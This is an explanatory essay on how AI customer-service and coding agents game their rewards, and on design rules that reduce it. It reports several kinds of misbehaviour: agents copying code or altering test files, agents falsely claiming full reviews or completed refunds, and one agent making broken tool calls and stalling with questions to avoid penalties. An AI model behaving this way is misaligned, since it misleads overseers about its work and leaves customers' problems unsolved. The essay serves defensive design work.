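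Miller and colleagues call a response *improvement* if it raises the quality the company wants, and *gaming* if it raises only the score. They measure the improvement that a rule *f* produces as

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where *Y* is the quality and E is the average.

A company might conclude that it should reward only causes of the goal, but Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a sign can also work. In a small model, work *X* raises quality *Y*, which raises a sign *Z*. The company rewards only *Z*. Changing *X* by *a* and *Z* by *b* costs

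½(*C*₁₁*a*² + 2*C*₁₂*ab* + *C*₂₂*b*²),

with *C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂² = 1. The best response changes *X* by −*C*₁₂, and quality changes by the same amount.

For the support agent, *X* is work on the problem and *Z* is the customer's silence. Under the same reward, quality rises by 0.5 if *C*₁₂ is −0.5, because working on the problem makes silence easier to get, and falls by 0.5 if *C*₁₂ is +0.5, because getting silence directly displaces the work. The company can therefore improve the agent's behavior without changing the reward, for example by giving customers an obvious way to reopen a ticket.

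Miller and colleagues also prove that any method that always finds a rule encouraging improvement, when one exists, could be used to work out which variables cause which. Past records alone generally aren't enough to do that, so the company needs an experiment or outside knowledge. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) likewise notes that learning in such settings requires some assumptions about causes.

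An experiment at Intercom shows how a score can rise without better answers. *Slower Feels Smarter* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that the company delayed answers from Fin, its AI customer service agent, by 5 to 20 seconds in a random tenth of conversations. The resolution rate rose by up to two percentage points, mainly because more customers left without comment, which counted as a resolution. Clicks on "that helped" also rose slightly, perhaps because people took the wait as a sign of effort. Intercom has since made Fin faster anyway, but an agent rewarded for resolutions could learn to wait if it controlled its own timing.

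### Reward an event close to the goal

The company could withhold the point if the customer contacts it again about the same problem within 30 days, through any channel. In the example, this removes 100 of the 170 false closures. The count falls to 750, and 9% of those are still false because the 70 customers who gave up count as successes.

As in advertising, rewarding a later event is safer only if that event is also harder to fake. With the later event, the agent no longer earns a point by telling customers to wait ten days, but it still earns one by making the company tiresome to contact.

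A field experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao used a similar measure. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared customer service workers who supervised an AI agent on standard requests with workers who handled every chat themselves. Across all chats, 43% of customers came back about the same issue within seven days. On the standard requests, the agent had no significant effect on that rate, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

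Measuring only repeat contacts would have hidden the drop in ratings. But ratings would also make a poor sole reward, since customers rated only 17% of chats. Wang and colleagues think the agent's communication style probably explains the lower ratings better than a failure to solve problems. The company can use both measures, but it then has to decide how many repeat contacts a rating point is worth.

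### Keep the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit tickets could merge a reopened ticket into an old one, or change the date the seven days began. The company needs a ticket record that its agent can't alter, like Google's record of when an installation started, which ad networks can't alter.

Developers of coding agents already apply this rule. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that earned rewards by copying finished code from a project's saved history or from leftover copies. The developers removed these copies. They also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent couldn't affect its score by changing them.

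Secrecy can also make an agent less useful. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored performance on ordinary tasks, but agents could still cheat by writing code that worked only on the tested cases.

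The company can run a similar test by giving its agent 100 tickets it can't solve, such as requests for refunds it isn't allowed to make, so every closure is false. If the agent closes 45 with full access to the records and 30 with read-only access, protecting the records prevents about a third of the false closures. The other 30 accurately record customers whom the agent persuaded to give up.

### Let no party's own report raise its credit

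Under An and colleagues' proposed peer-validated rule for advertising, each network's credit is based on its rivals' reports. A support agent has no rivals, but the company can check its claims against other records. If the agent tells a customer it has sent a refund, the company should count the refund only when the payment system shows it.

AI agents' reports about their own work are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that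 had looked at every file.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the same problem in simulated customer service. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

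Another seller of support agents, Zendesk, waits until a conversation has gone 72 hours without a follow-up, then has a language model read it. Only conversations that the model classifies as solved count against the client's paid allowance. This is stricter than counting silence alone as success, but the model has to rely partly on the agent's own account.

Advani tested five language models as judges of this kind. When shown one real success and one false one, the best model identified the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the models. Newer judges may do better, but a conversation doesn't show whether the money arrived.

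Suppose a judge approves 95% of the example's real closures and 80% of the false ones. It approves 646 real closures and 136 false ones, so the false share falls only from 20% to 17%. Checking the payment and delivery systems would catch more false closures, but the company has to connect those systems to the ticket system. For a question about how to use a product, the customer's statement may be the only evidence to check.

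### Audit a random sample

Auditors can check support tickets by phoning customers, as they can with insurance leads. If they check 200 randomly chosen closed tickets and find 40 unsolved, the share of all closed tickets that are unsolved is probably between 14% and 26%. They should choose the tickets after the agent has closed them, so that it can't treat audited customers differently.

Customers who don't answer the phone can distort the result. Suppose 20% of closures are false. If 70% of customers with solved problems answer but only 40% of customers with unsolved problems do, the auditors will find a false closure rate of 12.5%. Auditors should call several times and check other records for the customers they can't reach.

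Audits can also change what the agent learns, but penalties must be large if audits are rare. If auditors check 5% of closures and each unchecked false closure earns one point, the penalty has to exceed 19 points for false closures to lose points on average. The agent would make about 20 false closures for each penalty, so it would learn slowly. It could also learn to produce closures that only look good to auditors, so the company should keep some audit results out of training.

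Software can help auditors find bad cases. Advani trained simple programs on the wording of conversations, and they found four to eight times as many false successes as the best AI judge for the same number of human reviews. But the company still needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate of false successes, because the programs select suspicious tickets.

### Compare with a holdout

An agent can earn points for problems that solve themselves. In this invented example, every closure is real:

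| | Solved with the agent | Solved without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary service outage | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Billing error | 60% | 10% | 50 points |

If the agent can choose its tickets, it will choose outages over other tickets, much as an automated bidder targets people who are about to install the app anyway. The company can reduce this by subtracting from the reward the rate at which each type of ticket usually resolves itself. If the agent must take the next ticket, the subtraction doesn't change which reply scores best, but it still helps the company decide where to use the agent.

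Some AI tests give agents credit for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined a customer service test in which some requests, such as one to refund a nonrefundable ticket, should leave the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Running a do-nothing agent takes very little effort and shows how much of a score an agent can get without doing any work.

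With real customers, the result depends on what the comparison group gets. If human staff would have solved 700 of the 1,000 tickets, the agent solves 20 fewer, though it may cost much less. The Taobao experiment made this kind of comparison, so it measures the effect of replacing people's work rather than the effect of offering help.

The estimate of 180 extra solved problems is also uncertain. If auditors check 200 closures and 200 tickets from the comparison group, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 95 to 265. The effect can also change later. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier four-week test of an AI assistant at Alibaba with 5,940 workers. The day after the test ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to all its workers, which left no comparison group for measuring whether the effect lasted.

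### Delay part of the reward

Late payment deters some fraudulent ad networks, but delaying a model's reward helps only if the company learns something in the meantime. The company could give 0.3 points when the ticket closes and the other 0.7 after 30 days without another contact. If the customer comes back on day ten, the agent doesn't get the 0.7 points.

But the false closure still earns 0.3, while an honest handover earns nothing. The company could fix this by giving 0.65 points for a handover. Then, if the company detects every failed closure, closing a ticket itself earns the agent more on average only when it is more likely than not to solve the problem. A larger handover reward would lead the agent to hand over tickets it could have solved.

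Prompt handovers probably matter to customers. When the Taobao agent handed a chat to a person only after a monitoring program had detected frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats that people handled throughout, and repeat contacts were six percentage points more common. The comparison relied on matching, so part of the gap may exist because the handed-over chats were harder.

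Delaying a reward is difficult when a company updates its model often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that learns from users' reactions and can get a new version every five hours. At that rate, a reward delayed by 30 days could be 144 versions out of date. Jackson and colleagues try to use feedback on the current version, because older data makes training harder.

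A company can sometimes simulate the later result instead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase had shown whether the product met the buyer's needs. Language models supplied the ratings and the simulated results. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people:

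| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings, at least for simple purchases where it is clear whether the product meets the buyer's needs. A simulation may be much less accurate at predicting whether a support customer will still have the problem a month later.

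### Limit how fast the system acts on a sudden gain

Suppose a new version raises the number of counted closures from 850 to 920. It solves 736 problems instead of 680 if the false share stays at 20%, but only 672 if that share rises to 27%. The company can start by giving the new version 10% of its tickets and auditing those closures before giving it more.

If the gain is real, the limit delays it. With 10,000 tickets a week, holding the new version back from 90% of them for a week leaves about 500 problems unsolved that it would have solved. The limit also misses gaming that grows slowly, because no single step looks suspicious.

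Real gains can be sudden. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations were running on the new model. Intercom says one large client's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. In benchmarks Intercom shared with VentureBeat, the model resolved 73.1% of issues, two percentage points more than the best competing models.

The two-point lead is no larger than the increase Intercom once got by making customers wait, so a gain of this size doesn't by itself show that an agent solves more problems. The new model answers faster than its competitors, so waiting can't explain its lead, and nothing suggests that these gains are false. Evidence that slower expansion reduces reward hacking is hard to find, and the case for it rests mainly on calculations like these and similar ones for automated bidders.

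### Watch where gaming moves after a fix

Fixing one loophole can make another more attractive. For example, better emulator detection gave fraudsters reason to use device farms. Composer, the coding agent that Jackson and colleagues describe, found several loopholes. Its developers at first discarded examples in which it used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. The developers then started counting those calls as failures.

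In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied repeated fixes in 72 simulated sets of rules. When their model found a loophole, they added a written rule against it and continued training. The new rules pushed the model towards subtler loopholes and often blocked a particular trick without removing the weakness behind it. A language model simulated the consequences, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen in real institutions.

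The support company should therefore track what happens to tickets that no longer count as closed. Suppose its 30-day rule cuts false closures from 170 to 90, but the number of customers who leave after an unnecessary clarifying question rises from 20 to 95. The closure figures improve greatly, but the total number of customers left without help falls only from 190 to 185. Intercom doesn't charge for conversations that end with an unanswered clarifying question, but an agent penalized for failed answers could still ask such questions to avoid the penalty.

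Watching more measures also produces more false alarms. Auditing a random sample of all tickets is a useful backstop because it can reveal unsolved problems wherever the agent has moved them.

### Training, deployment and fairness to users

Developers can apply most of these rules more strictly in training, where they control the whole environment and no real customer is waiting for help.

| Rule | In training | With real customers |
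|---|---|---|
| Reward a close event | Score the final state of a simulated account | Count repeat contacts and completed refunds |
| Protect the record | Restore the test files before scoring | Give read-only access to ticket history |
| Ignore self-reports | Check the simulated database | Check payment and delivery systems |
| Audit at random | Read a sample of high-scoring attempts | Phone a sample of customers |
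| Use a holdout | Run a do-nothing agent on every task | Withhold the agent from some ordinary tickets |
| Delay part of the reward | Simulate later results | Correct scores when customers return |
| Limit sudden gains | Inspect them before training further | Expand in stages |
| Watch for new gaming | Compare behavior before and after each fix | Track handovers and abandoned tickets |

Holdouts are the hardest of these to use fairly. A company shouldn't leave someone who is locked out of a bank account or reporting a dangerous product with only a help page. It can exclude urgent tickets and let everyone else ask for a person, but the result then provides no evidence about urgent cases. If many people in the comparison group ask for a person, the test no longer measures what the help pages achieve by themselves.

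Intercom limited the harm in its delay experiment by keeping the waits within Fin's normal range. It also assigned delays separately for each conversation, so a customer who had one slow answer would probably get a normal one next time. But the company designed the test so that customers wouldn't notice it, and those who didn't know about it couldn't decline to take part.

Delaying the agent's reward doesn't harm customers as long as the company fixes unsolved problems as soon as it finds them. But delaying pay can harm people who share the work with the agent. Taobao's workers earned money for each chat, including those that the AI agent handled under their supervision. If Alibaba held back that pay for 30 days to check whether the chats the agent closed were really resolved, the workers would have to wait for their money because of a check on the AI.
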